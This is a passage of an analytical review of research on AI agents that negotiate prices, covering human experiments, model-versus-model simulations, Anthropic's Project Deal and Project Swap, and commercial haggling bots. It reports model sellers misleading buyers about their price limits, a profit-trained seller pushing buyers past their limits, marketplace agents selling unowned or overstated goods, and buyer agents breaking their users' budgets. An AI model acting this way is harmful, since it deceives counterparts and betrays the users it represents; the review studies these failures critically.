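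### Better language and tougher tactics

In *Customer – Software Agent Negotiations Using Large Language Model*, Vahidov and Carbonneau (2025) had people negotiate with a software agent that sold phone plans. One version of the agent used a language model to write its offers and the other did not. The version with the language model reached agreements at better prices.

The agent acts for the company, so "better" presumably means better for the seller. If the plans were otherwise equivalent, the customers who dealt with the language model paid more. That is a reason to be wary of fluent text, which the researchers expected to improve both results and people's impressions of the agent. But the comparison is between two pieces of software, so it doesn't show whether either would leave customers worse off than a human salesperson would.

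Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025) reversed the roles in three Maastricht experiments, reported in *Brave new procurement deals*. People played suppliers, and a chatbot based on ChatGPT negotiated as the buyer. Two experiments used undergraduate business students in a laboratory, and the third used professional negotiators online. Walmart similarly uses chatbots to negotiate prices and terms with its suppliers.

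The researchers instructed the chatbot to negotiate either competitively or collaboratively. The competitive version won a larger discount and better payment terms, and it finished sooner. People who dealt with the collaborative version trusted it more, were more satisfied with the outcome, and were keener to negotiate with it again. Whether the item was non-critical or a bottleneck item (one that a firm would struggle to get elsewhere) made no significant difference.

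In this experiment, people who faced the competitive chatbot got worse terms and were less satisfied, so asking people how satisfied they were would have identified the version that left them more money. That is more reassuring than the bicycle example, in which the friendly seller charged more than the curt one. It also fits the MIT competition, where warmer agents earned fewer points in completed deals over several terms.

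But these instructions affected both what the chatbot asked for and how it asked. People may have disliked the competitive version for its manner, its terms, or both. An experimenter could separate these effects by giving both versions the same schedule of prices and concessions and changing only the wording. If people still preferred the friendly version, it would show that a firm can raise satisfaction without giving up any money.

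Herold and colleagues also compared the language of the two sides and found that suppliers matched the competitive chatbot's style more closely, which implies that they too became more insistent and intimidating. A buyer who reacts this way to a pushy AI seller may get a worse deal or none, and a low score for the process would partly reflect his own behavior.

These results favour the competitive agent for a seller who will never meet the buyer again, as long as the agent still closes its deals. A shop that relies on repeat customers has more reason to prefer the collaborative one. However, participants only said they wanted to deal with the chatbot again, and they might change their minds if another firm offered better terms.

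### Exact payoffs and missing goods

In the points game, as with induced values, researchers know exactly what each side gained. Fu and colleagues can therefore measure a gap of 3.5 points between people's first offers to humans and to the AI, a difference too small to detect reliably in ordinary sales.

The sums were small. Each point was worth 40 yen, and only one round in ten counted towards a participant's pay. Offering the AI 3.5 points less saved a person 140 yen if the AI accepted and that round counted, or 14 yen on average. Participants earned a total of 2,324 yen on average for about an hour. People may treat an AI differently when $35 on a bicycle or $2,000 on a car is at stake, and the experiment can't show in which direction.

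Bargaining over points also excludes most of what a dishonest or persuasive seller could do. The seller cannot praise points, exaggerate their condition or hide a defect, and a player who accepts 40 points will not later discover that they were worth only 20. Schneider and colleagues allowed free conversation about a car but had no valuations. An experiment that combined their open chat with induced values and some faulty tokens would more closely resemble a real sale.

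Participants were unusual buyers too. In Osaka, 67 per cent were undergraduates and 86 per cent regularly used ChatGPT. They also had more practice than most buyers of a used bicycle. Their first offers fell by almost one point per round, and in the later rounds they accepted nearly all of the AI's low offers. An occasional buyer is probably more like a participant in the first round than one in the tenth. The professionals in Maastricht and the wide range of ages at Schneider and colleagues' event partly make up for the number of students in Osaka, but neither group was buying something it wanted.

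The experiments by Fu and colleagues and by Herold and colleagues are the most useful models for a test of AI sellers because they measured both money and feelings for the same people. Schneider and colleagues recorded prices and talked to some participants, but did not use a scale to measure their feelings. Chen and Huang reported differences in money, as did Vahidov and Carbonneau. Future studies could add the SVI and compare each person's answers with that person's surplus.

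Participants in the car and points experiments knew they were bargaining with an AI, unlike the man who went to collect Matt Robb's keyboard. When Fu and colleagues replaced a human opponent with GPT-5.4, they changed both how the opponent behaved and what participants believed about it. A fuller design would randomly assign buyers to a human or an AI seller, then tell half the buyers in each group which one they had and tell the other half nothing. Researchers could then measure the effect of the sellers' conduct by comparing the uninformed buyers across the two groups, and the effect of knowing by comparing informed and uninformed buyers within each group. They would also need to ask the uninformed buyers afterwards what they thought the seller was, since many might assume it was a person.

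## Simulations in which a model plays the buyer

Experiments that pay people to bargain are slow and expensive, so most published figures on AI sellers come from tests in which another language model plays the buyer. Miceli-Barone and colleagues estimate that they spent about $1,000 on 1,280 negotiations between commercial models, including grading by a model. The researcher writes the buyer's valuation into the instructions and therefore knows the surplus exactly. The researcher can also rerun the same sale with the same limits and a different seller, which is impossible with a person who remembers the first attempt.

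A simulation in which a model plays the buyer shows fairly directly how an AI agent might do when bargaining on a buyer's behalf. For people who bargain for themselves, it can only predict how they would fare, and the accuracy of that prediction depends on how closely the model resembles them.

### Knowing the buyer's limit

In a study from May 2026, Miceli-Barone and colleagues had each of five models haggle with a copy of itself over ten groceries. They drew each side's price limit at random, always with the buyer's above the seller's, so every negotiation had a worthwhile deal. In each round, both sides simultaneously submitted a price and a message. They traded at the midpoint of the two prices as soon as the buyer's price reached the seller's, and got nothing if they hadn't traded within six rounds.

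The researchers varied who knew both limits. The table gives the buyer's share of the available surplus, counting failed talks as zero.

| Model on both sides | Both know | Only the seller knows | Only the buyer knows | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
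| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 35% | 40% |

With all five models, the better-informed side got the smaller share of the surplus, although game theory predicts that it will take most of it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides, the bicycle would cost about $124 if only the seller knew both limits and about $155 if only the buyer did. Miceli-Barone and colleagues observe that the informed side tended to move towards an extreme opening offer from the uninformed side.

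The informed sellers were not deliberately generous. GPT-5.2 graded their honesty from 0 (lying outright about their limit) to 4 (helping the buyer at their own expense), and they averaged between 1.04 and 1.25, where 1 means misleading without technically lying. The uninformed buyers averaged between 2.25 and 2.58 for credulity, where 2 means weighing the seller's claims critically and 3 means trusting them without pushing back.

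The experiment can't show whether the sellers' dishonesty harmed the buyers, because no group of sellers had instructions to be honest. An honest seller who knew both limits might have done even worse. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the misleading claims were not credible enough to drive the price, but elsewhere they attribute the uneven prices to deceptive informed agents and credulous uninformed ones, which would have moved prices the other way.

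Lies and bad deals did occur together in individual negotiations. In one, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that would have accepted $1.32 for a loaf of bread claimed it couldn't go below $2.30. The buyer, whose limit was $2.64, paid $2.30 and kept only 26 per cent of the surplus.

### A seller trained for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to sell. Its reward was the seller's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, so it was not rewarded for the buyer's gain. The buyer was a copy of the same model without this training, and it didn't know the seller's limit.

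With the harsher of two training methods, the average deal closed above the buyer's limit by 2.5 per cent of the bargaining zone. For the bicycle, that would be a price of $182. The buyer's average result fell from a gain of 63 per cent of the available surplus to a loss of 3 per cent. The seller's rate of closing deals fell by 28 percentage points, and its honesty score fell by 0.72 points.

With the other method, the seller's rate of closed deals fell by only 13 percentage points, and its own gain reportedly rose by more, at 31 per cent of the available surplus compared with 18 per cent. Learning to push buyers past their limits was therefore the less profitable of the two approaches.

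When the researchers trained one model to play both buyer and seller, a buyer with a limit of $6.17 paid $6.50 for a bag of salt. Both sides opened with bland remarks about finding a price that suited everyone. A person reading those messages would find nothing wrong, and the loss can be detected only because the buyer's limit is known.

These losses depend as much on the buyer as on the seller. A trade could happen only if the buyer's offer reached the seller's price, so the buyer, a small model with its reasoning switched off, could lose only by offering more than the goods were worth to it. A person who is sure the bicycle is worth $180 to him is unlikely to offer $182. The seller had also trained against this same buyer. The CraigslistBargain bot optimized for utility had similar training, and it lost most of its deals with real people.

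### Real products and broken budgets

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied buyers who delegate the negotiation to a model. They collected the retail prices and features of 100 real products (electronics, vehicles and property) and had GPT-4o estimate the wholesale costs. Nine models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-3.5, then haggled over a sample of 50 products as both buyer and seller. The buyer's instructions were to get the lowest price, refuse anything over budget and avoid revealing the budget unless necessary.

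To measure how much a weak agent costs its user, the researchers compared 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. The seller in the table is always DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025.

| Buyer | Average discount from retail price | Average payment | Extra paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | $1,423,090 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% | $1,438,834 | 1.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.0% | $1,452,699 | 2.1% |
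| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.1% | $1,454,633 | 2.2% |

(For Qwen2.5-7B the paper prints 2.09 per cent, but its average payments give 2.2.)

The finding that weaker buyers pay about 2 per cent more mostly reflects what they pay for property. The average payment is $1.4 million, so a buyer could pay 50 per cent more for a phone with almost no effect on the result. The discounts are more informative because they appear to be averages of percentages. The two weakest buyers got about half the discount that DeepSeek-R1 did.

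A buyer who faces a strong seller may still gain little from using a better agent. The average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points between seller models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points between buyer models when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

The buyer models also sometimes exceeded their budgets. The rate of over-budget purchases was 11.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.3 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 4.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B. The other six models had rates between 0.4 and 3 per cent. These averages depend on the budgets Zhu and colleagues chose, which ranged from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the wholesale cost. Models overspent only when the budget was below the retail price.

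When users had generous budgets, their agents tended to accept any price within the budget. The average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller at the generous end of the budget range than at the other end. Some buyers paid more than the retail price, often after the seller asked for their budget and they revealed it. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never paid more than retail.

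Buyer surplus alone would not reveal such a mistake. Suppose a man values the bicycle at $240 and tells his agent so, and the agent pays $210. His surplus is $30, but without an agent he could have bought the bicycle at its listing price of $200. A person haggling for himself would hardly make this error, so the error is much better evidence about buying agents than about human buyers.

The budgets are spending caps, not valuations, so Zhu and colleagues' figures measure how much buyers paid and whether they obeyed their users, but not how much anyone benefited from the purchases.

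### Which model plays the buyer, and how patiently

Whether an AI seller looks fair in a simulation can depend on which model plays the buyer. In the July 2026 version of their study, Liang and Xu compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. Only the buyer, a firm, knew the demand for the product.

When models from the same provider played both sides, buyers kept an average of 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's Gemini and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen. For the bicycle, those shares would mean prices of $148, $140 and $124. The Qwen buyers did well partly because Qwen models were poor sellers. The strongest Qwen model kept only 27 per cent of the surplus when it sold to other providers' models.

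Among models from the same provider, more capable buyers usually did better. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer kept 37.9 per cent and the weaker GPT-5-mini kept 35.2 per cent. Capability mattered much more for avoiding losses. The least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6 per cent and the best group in none. Broken limits like those that Zhu and colleagues found may therefore be rare in agents that run on the best current models, at least when the instructions state how to calculate the profit, as they did here. Cheap or free shopping agents may not run on those models.

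The patience written into the instructions, stated as discount factors, affected how the surplus was divided even more than the model did. Model capability, the demand known only to the buyer and the choice of who made the first offer together accounted for only 10 per cent of the explained variation. That figure depends on the range of discount factors that Liang and Xu tried. The best setting for a firm varied with the role and the model.

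In a test of AI sellers, simulated buyers will tend to do well if the researcher makes them patient and badly if impatient. Researchers cannot infer much about human shoppers from either result until someone has measured how patient those shoppers are.

Results also depend on whether the two sides can exchange messages. When Liang and Xu allowed only numbers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent for GPT-5-mini, but for Google's two stronger models the change favoured sellers. Among people, talking before bidding had helped pairs to reach deals. The effect of removing messages in simulations is a poor guide to its effect on people.

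### Asking people which deal was better

Oh and colleagues brought human judgment into the scoring. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, simulates nine kinds of market, including monopolies, sales by instalment and sellers with a bad reputation. Their score for the buyer, MERIT, adds three parts:

- consumer surplus: (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's cost)
- negotiation power: (opening price − price) / (opening price − seller's cost)
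- acquisition ratio: how similar the item bought is to the item the buyer wanted, according to a program that compares their descriptions

To set the weights, the researchers recruited 180 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 20 for each of nine products. Each read 20 pairs of conversations between models and chose the one that was better from the buyer's perspective. In ten pairs both buyers got the product they wanted, at different prices. In the other ten, the two conversations ended with different products. The researchers discarded the answers of people who failed an attention check, then chose the weights that best predicted the remaining choices:

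- MERIT = 1.01 × consumer surplus + 0.88 × negotiation power + 1.10 × acquisition ratio

MERIT's fit was 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A score based on profit alone reached 0.68.

The obvious reason for the gap is that profit doesn't account for which camera the buyer got. People knew that the buyer was eager for a DSLR, and a cheap film camera was a poor substitute. This is a reason to give each item its own valuation, which buyer surplus can do. If the DSLR is worth $550 to the buyer and the film camera $300, paying $450 for the first gives $100 of surplus, and paying $250 for the second gives $50. The researchers could also fit MERIT's weights to these choices, whereas profit had no weights to fit.

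When only one item is for sale, the similarity part of the score is always 1, so any purchase scores at least 1.10, while leaving without a deal scores zero. For example, buying the bicycle at its opening price of $200 scores higher than leaving without it.

| Outcome | Buyer surplus | MERIT |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $140 | $40 | 2.14 |
| Pays $165 | $15 | 1.60 |
| Pays $190 | −$10 | 1.19 |
| Leaves | $0 | 0 |

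(At $190, the consumer surplus part counts as zero, because Oh and colleagues keep it between 0 and 1.)

GPT-5.1 played the buyer against a DeepSeek-v3.2 seller using two methods. One closed 50.4 per cent of the talks and earned the buyer an average of $25.10 per attempt, while the other closed 99.6 per cent and earned $22.50. MERIT scores the second method well above the first, at 1.85 against 1.42, although it earned the buyer less. Some people may prefer a near-certain purchase to slightly more money, but the survey can't show this, because every conversation in the published examples ends in a deal and the questions are about which of two negotiations was better.

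The raters were also onlookers, answering questions about someone else's bargain without wanting a camera or spending any money. MERIT is therefore evidence of what onlookers think a good deal looks like, rather than of how buyers feel about their own deals.

### Missing goods and false descriptions

Most simulations assume that the goods exist and match their description. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) drops this assumption. It simulates a marketplace for used goods with 100 agents, each of which can buy and sell. The platform records what every agent owns and the condition of each item, so the researchers can check a seller's claims.

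The agents' ordinary instructions are to get as much surplus as they legitimately can for their users, and to give no priority to the other side's convenience or feelings. Sellers may stress that an item is scarce and don't have to volunteer minor weaknesses. But they must not lie or invent interest from other buyers, and they must disclose serious defects and answer direct questions about condition truthfully. Within these rules, the agents are free to negotiate the price.

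Wang and colleagues count six kinds of failure:

- overstating an item's condition
- listing an item the seller doesn't own
- promising one item to several buyers
- trying to confirm a sale before inspection or delivery
- sharing or asking for personal information, or moving the deal off the platform
- claiming a reputation that the records don't support

The list doesn't include charging an excessive price or inventing a rival buyer, although the instructions forbid inventing one. An agent could therefore frighten the man into paying $179 for the bicycle and still get a clean record.

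The researchers let three such markets run for 30 simulated days, then copied each one and had a different model run the same 20 agents for another week. Under the ordinary instructions, all five tested models promised the same item to several buyers. This was easy to do by accident, since accepting an offer did not reserve the item, but a buyer could still arrive to find the item sold.

The next table shows what share of the tested agents' agreed sales the platform recorded as complete even though the item was unavailable or worse than described.

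| Tested seller | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |

The risk can grow even when nobody tells an agent to cheat. In another set of runs, Wang and colleagues gave the 20 agents deadlines for buying and selling and repeated that they should use only goods they owned. Attempts to promise an item twice rose from 71 to 107. The share of the tested agents' completed purchases affected by a missing, double-promised or overstated item rose from 14 to 19 per cent, though not in every one of the three markets.

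What happened to the buyers afterwards is less clear. In these sales both agents had confirmed the transaction, including the buyer that should have received nothing. The buyers could use an inspection tool, but it returned the quality stored with the listing instead of checking the seller's actual item. Their acceptance therefore does not show that they were careless, or that a person holding a damaged phone would have paid for it. Wang and colleagues also calculate that if every inspection revealed the problem and the buyer refused, the share of agreed deals that count as completed would fall from 86 to 70 per cent under the ordinary instructions.

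The earnings figures cover only what the agents made from selling. Weekly earnings per tested agent rose from about $20 to $33 when the agents were instructed to exploit others, mostly through sales of goods they had never owned. A matching figure for buyers would require valuing each item both as described and as received, as with the bicycle with the cracked frame.

### Can a model stand in for a person?

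Qian and colleagues' trading game is a useful test because people and models played it under the same rules. Both captured similar shares of the available surplus, but the models mostly proposed cautious trades with concessions that others accepted, while people took more risks and paid more attention to fairness.

Similar totals don't show that a model can replace a person in this game, because an AI seller would be dealing with the buyer's behaviour, which can differ even when the totals match. If the seller opens with a harsh price, a model might make a concession, while a person might find the price insulting and refuse. A simulation would then overstate the seller's profit and the harm to buyers who stay, and would miss the buyers who leave.

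Oh and colleagues give an example of the opposite error. A GPT-4o-mini buyer offered $480 for a camera, then lowered its offer to $475 and then $450 before returning to $480, which the seller accepted. Most human sellers would resent an offer that kept getting worse. The researchers conclude that models cannot yet fully stand in for human negotiators.

Simulated buyers are most useful for finding faults in an AI seller. If the seller gets a model to pay $182 for a bicycle worth $180 to it, or sells it a tablet that doesn't exist, the seller's owner can fix the fault before the seller deals with people. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because people have weaknesses that the model may lack. They get tired, feel sorry for someone who is moving house, and can talk themselves into wanting the bicycle more.

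No person loses $2 when a simulated buyer overpays, or is pleased when it gets a bargain. If the simulated buyer fills in the SVI and gives the seller a 6 for listening, it is only predicting what a person would answer. The moderate correlation between model and human ratings in the MIT competition is some evidence that models can predict these answers, but it doesn't show whether a model can detect the few conversations that went badly wrong.

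Researchers can check a simulation by having people play the buyer with some of the same sellers and the same induced values. The invented figures below give the average buyer surplus with two agents.

| Buyers | With agent A | With agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Models | $40 | $30 |
| People, first possibility | $25 | $15 |
| People, second possibility | $15 | $25 |

A simulation that is wrong about how much buyers gain may still be right about which of two AI sellers is better for them, and a shop could then use it to choose between the sellers. If the simulation ranks them in the wrong order, it would lead the shop to choose the worse one for buyers. The people who bargained with the agents should also fill in the Subjective Value Inventory (SVI), and a model that has read their conversations should predict their answers, so that the researcher can compare the predicted and actual answers for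 each person.

Comparing simulated buyers with people once is not enough if the seller keeps learning from simulated buyers. Each round of training can teach the seller tricks that work only on models, or make it better at exploiting a weakness that people share with models, and the earlier comparison does not measure either effect.

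## Evidence from real goods and deployed selling agents

In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let AI agents trade their own belongings, including a snowboard, a broken folding bike and 19 ping-pong balls. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports the prices and what people thought of the deals. Agents negotiated for both buyers and sellers, so the experiment can't show how a person would have fared negotiating against an agent.

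### Four copies of one market

Before trading began, each participant spent less than ten minutes telling Claude, Anthropic's model, what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the office's Slack without checking with the participants. Afterwards Anthropic gave each person a gift card for $100, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

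Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The agents agreed on 782 trades across the four markets. Participants then answered a survey about their results in each market, without knowing how the markets differed or which one was real. After the survey, Anthropic revealed that the real market was one of the two all-Opus ones, and people exchanged the goods from its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000 in total.

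Every comparison between Opus and Haiku therefore depends on the two mixed markets, from which nobody received any goods. People also gave their opinions before the exchange, so the survey could not measure disappointment with the goods. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The second is probably worth much less to him than the first, but the purchase would still count as a success in a tally of completed deals.

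### What a stronger model was worth

The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Opus compared with Haiku | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
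| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.63 points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.217 higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so $2.45 is about a fifth of the typical price. The average person bought nearly three items per market and sold about the same number. At these rates, a Haiku user would have ended up roughly $14 behind an Opus user, not counting the deals that Haiku missed.

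Because Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets, the difference is unlikely to come from Opus users having better things to sell. Based on the p-value, though, the true saving for buyers could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 cents to $4.40 per item. Anthropic also acknowledges that the figures may overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades.

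Anthropic's average prices by pairing show a larger gap, but this is weaker evidence than the $2.45 gap, which compares prices for the same item. Opus agents sold to Haiku buyers for an average of $24.18 and to Opus buyers for $18.63. The blogger dgallitelli, who read the technical appendix, takes this 30 per cent gap as a sign that strong agents were exploiting weak ones, but the two groups of buyers may have bought different things. The appendix figures also show that when the seller's agent was Haiku, Haiku buyers paid only 85 cents more than Opus buyers ($19.69 against $18.84).

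None of these figures is a buyer surplus, because they leave out what the item was worth to the buyer. An Opus agent sold the broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. In one of the markets, the buyer's agent had announced that it could spend up to $100 on the right bike. If this bike was worth $100 to him, his surplus was $35 at the higher price and $62 at the lower one. But he gave his instructions before he knew that the bike needed repairs. If it was worth only $60 to him in that state, he lost $5 at the higher price and gained $22 at the lower one.

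Anthropic asked participants what prices they expected, so it could have estimated surplus from their answers, with some caution. It could then have judged whether Opus users' two extra deals were worth making. The number of deals alone doesn't show this, because it also rises when an agent buys something its owner may not need, such as a second snowboard.

The data don't show whether telling an agent to haggle aggressively changed what buyers paid. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid 56 cents more per item than others (p = 0.778), but the figures are compatible with anything from a saving of about $3.30 per item to an extra cost of about $4.50. Aggressive instructions could therefore have been worth as much to a buyer as the stronger model. This means the figures don't support Anthropic's conclusion that the model mattered much more than the instructions, or dgallitelli's stronger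 claim that prompting is a placebo. People also chose their own instructions, while models were assigned at random, so the comparison between instructions is weaker evidence than the comparison between models.

### Did the losers notice?

The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people with weaker agents had no idea they were losing out. Anthropic also writes that they didn't seem to notice, but adds that it did not design the experiment to examine this closely. The claim rests on three survey results: satisfaction hardly differed, fairness ratings were almost identical, and many people preferred what Haiku got them.

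The survey found no significant difference in satisfaction between Opus and Haiku users, but with so few participants, this is weak evidence that there was none. Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it. Given the p-value of 0.378, the effect of using Opus instead of Haiku could plausibly be anywhere from a drop in satisfaction of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.7.

The rankings have the same problem. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them (61 per cent) ranked their Opus results higher. That is the direction one would expect if people did notice, but it is not statistically significant (p = 0.345). At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be significant. If 65 per cent of all people preferred the stronger model's results, a sample of 28 would reach 20 only 31 per cent of the time, so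 an experiment of this size would usually miss a preference of that strength.

The average fairness ratings, 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents, don't show whether individual deals were fair. dgallitelli gives 4.053 and 4.045, which reverses the order, but the gap is negligible either way. The scale runs from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so a deal that badly cheats the buyer and one that badly cheats the seller average out to 4, the same as two fair deals.

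This could hide the disadvantage Anthropic was looking for. Suppose 1 means unfair to the buyer and 7 means unfair to the seller. A weak agent pays too much when it buys and accepts too little when it sells, while a strong agent does the reverse.

| Agent | Rating of its purchase | Rating of its sale | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 (unfair to the buyer) | 6 (unfair to the seller) | 4 |
| Strong | 6 (unfair to the seller) | 2 (unfair to the buyer) | 4 |

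In this invented case, both owners correctly saw who had lost out in every deal, yet their average ratings are identical. Anthropic could check for this by recoding each answer as unfair to the person answering, fair, or unfair to the other side. Measuring each rating's distance from 4 would also help, just as absolute distance from a fair split reveals overcharges that a signed average hides. According to dgallitelli, Anthropic has not released the data, so nobody outside the company can run these checks.

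Participants were also rating deals with colleagues, negotiated by their employer's product. One told Claude that he wanted to be seen as nice and "not a haggler". Such participants may be reluctant to call a deal unfair. This would not affect the price comparison, but it could pull fairness ratings towards 4 whichever model had negotiated.

It is also possible that people noticed and didn't mind. Losing $14 of a free $100 may not bother a well-paid software engineer, but someone spending their own savings on a car might react differently to losing the same percentage.

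It may still be true that people who get worse deals don't notice. Larrick and Wu found that people overestimate their share of the gains even when they negotiate for themselves, and an owner who never sees the conversation has less information to judge by. Project Deal's participants saw their results from all four markets side by side, which no ordinary customer would. But the experiment did not directly test whether they could tell when a weaker model had represented them. Anthropic could have told them that this had happened in one of two markets and asked which one. If about half had guessed correctly, in a much larger sample, that would have been good evidence that they could not detect the disadvantage.

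### Trading books instead of money

Anthropic's next experiment, *Project Swap* (published in September 2026), came closer to measuring what people gained. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then swapped the books. Participants also ranked ten books, so the researchers could compare each agent's estimate of its owner's taste with the owner's ranking.

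The agents put 61 per cent of pairs of books in the right order, or about 27 of the 45 pairs that ten books make. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but guessing would get 50 per cent. The market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their owners, not because they traded badly.

A buyer's agent may get an excellent price for a bicycle the buyer doesn't much want, and a comparison with the going price would count this as a success. Researchers can detect the mistake by asking buyers to rank the items, without putting a dollar value on any of them. But a ranking doesn't measure how much a buyer lost. Someone who gets their third choice may have lost almost nothing or ended up with something they will never use.

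The researchers also reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again made more difference than the instructions. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Financial Times report, agents told to be tough and unsentimental did slightly better. Some cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that their owners had ranked lower so that every participant would get one, which helped the other employees but left the agents' owners with books they wanted less.

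凤凰网 also reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers serve their clients while keeping outcomes fair. The company declined to comment. It is reportedly weighing how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation. Consulting the owner before the book trade would have let her decide whether to accept the worse book.

### What companies publish about their agents

Firms that build or use negotiating agents in ordinary business publish much less about the people on the other side.

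| Agent | Counterpart | Main published results | Results about the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FishBargain | Buyers of used goods | Closing rate, number of turns, price | None apart from the price |
| Nibble | Online shoppers | Purchases, order size, discounts | Discounts |
| Walmart's chatbot | Suppliers | Closing rate, savings, payment terms | Whether suppliers found it easy to use |
| Project Vend | Customers of an office shop | Profit and mistakes | Anecdotes |

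FishBargain haggles for sellers on Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for used goods. Kong and colleagues report that the full system reached a deal in 69.3 per cent of negotiations, compared with 55.3 per cent for a simpler version. It also got higher prices, at 15.4 per cent of the way from the seller's minimum to the listing price, compared with 4.8 per cent. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged from the conversations whether the two sides had agreed and at what price, so the figures are not based on payment records.

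The bicycle had a minimum of $100 and a listing price of $200, so those percentages correspond to prices of about $105 and $115. If the percentages cover only closed deals, they allow rough estimates of what buyers would gain.

| What the bicycle is worth to the buyer | Average surplus with the simpler version | Average surplus with FishBargain |
|---|---|---|
| $180 | $42 | $45 |
| $120 | $8 | $3 |

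(These are averages over all talks, with failed talks counted as zero, and assume that both kinds of buyer get the same price and the same closing rate.)

The keen buyer does slightly better with the agent that charges more, because that agent loses fewer sales, but the buyer who would pay only $120 does worse. Kong and colleagues didn't have buyers' valuations, so they couldn't have told which case was more common on Xianyu. They asked three people to compare responses in 100 conversations, but only on persuasiveness, coherence, naturalness and overall quality, and a more persuasive response is not necessarily better for the buyer.

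Xianyu may already have the data for a better test. At each turn, FishBargain picks one of its sales tactics at random, such as offering a gift, making a joke or warning that the item may soon sell out. Buyers who got the warning in FishBargain's first reply should otherwise resemble buyers who got a joke. If a larger share of the warned buyers later returned their purchases or complained, the warning would be a likely cause. The comparison should use only the first reply, since buyers who chat for longer are more likely to get a warning at some point.

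Meta's researchers took a similarly narrow view of a Facebook Marketplace assistant that handled listings and messages but did not haggle. *FaMA* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the assistant completed about 98 per cent of its test tasks and cut the time needed to answer five enquiries from 50 seconds to 25. The time saved does not measure whether the five people got a correct answer. The assistant asked its user to confirm every action before taking it, which would have helped the man who came for Matt Robb's keyboard.

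### A discount that is smaller than the pop-up

Nibble's published results are mostly advertising. On a page for shop owners, Nibble claims to have more than doubled the share of visitors who buy, while increasing order values and protecting margins. It also says it chats with more than 25,000 users a month for a total of over 500 hours. That is a little more than a minute per user, so shoppers at least don't seem to lose much time.

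The furniture retailer Industry West gave Digital Commerce 360 more useful figures. Of shoppers who start to haggle, 28 per cent reach an agreement, and 11 per cent of those go on to buy. Out of 1,000 hagglers, 280 would therefore agree on a price and about 31 would pay it. Counting agreements as sales would overstate the bot's success ninefold. The other 249 would get a discount code that expires within 48 hours and not use it. They may have found something cheaper, changed their minds, or only wanted to see how low the bot would go. Asking them why they left would be more informative than surveying more buyers.

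Industry West's average negotiated discount was also smaller than the 20 per cent it offers new customers in a pop-up in return for an email address. Suppose a new customer haggles over a $500 chair and gets 15 per cent off. She pays $425, but she could have bought the chair for $400 without haggling. Measured against the pop-up price, the average haggler who was eligible for it did badly. A returning customer can't use the pop-up offer, so for her the same $425 is a saving of $75 on the list price.

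The retailer's marketing chief hoped to go further by cutting the pop-up offer to 10 per cent and letting Nibble give between 15 and 20 per cent. If hagglers then averaged 18 per cent off, he said, the shop would keep more margin and shoppers would be happy with a discount they had agreed to. He may be right about how shoppers would feel, but new customers who don't haggle would pay $450 for the chair instead of $400, and those who do would pay $410 on average.

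Accounts from buyers are scarce and come from people with a reason to write. In 404 Media's *AI Hell Is Begging a Chatbot for a $5 Discount*, a reporter who tried to get the best deal on a light fixture calls Nibble one of the worst uses of a chatbot he has seen. Fortune (2024) found shoppers on social media comparing who had got the biggest discount. The reporter disliked the process while the shoppers treated it as a competition, so an average process score for Nibble might not describe either experience.

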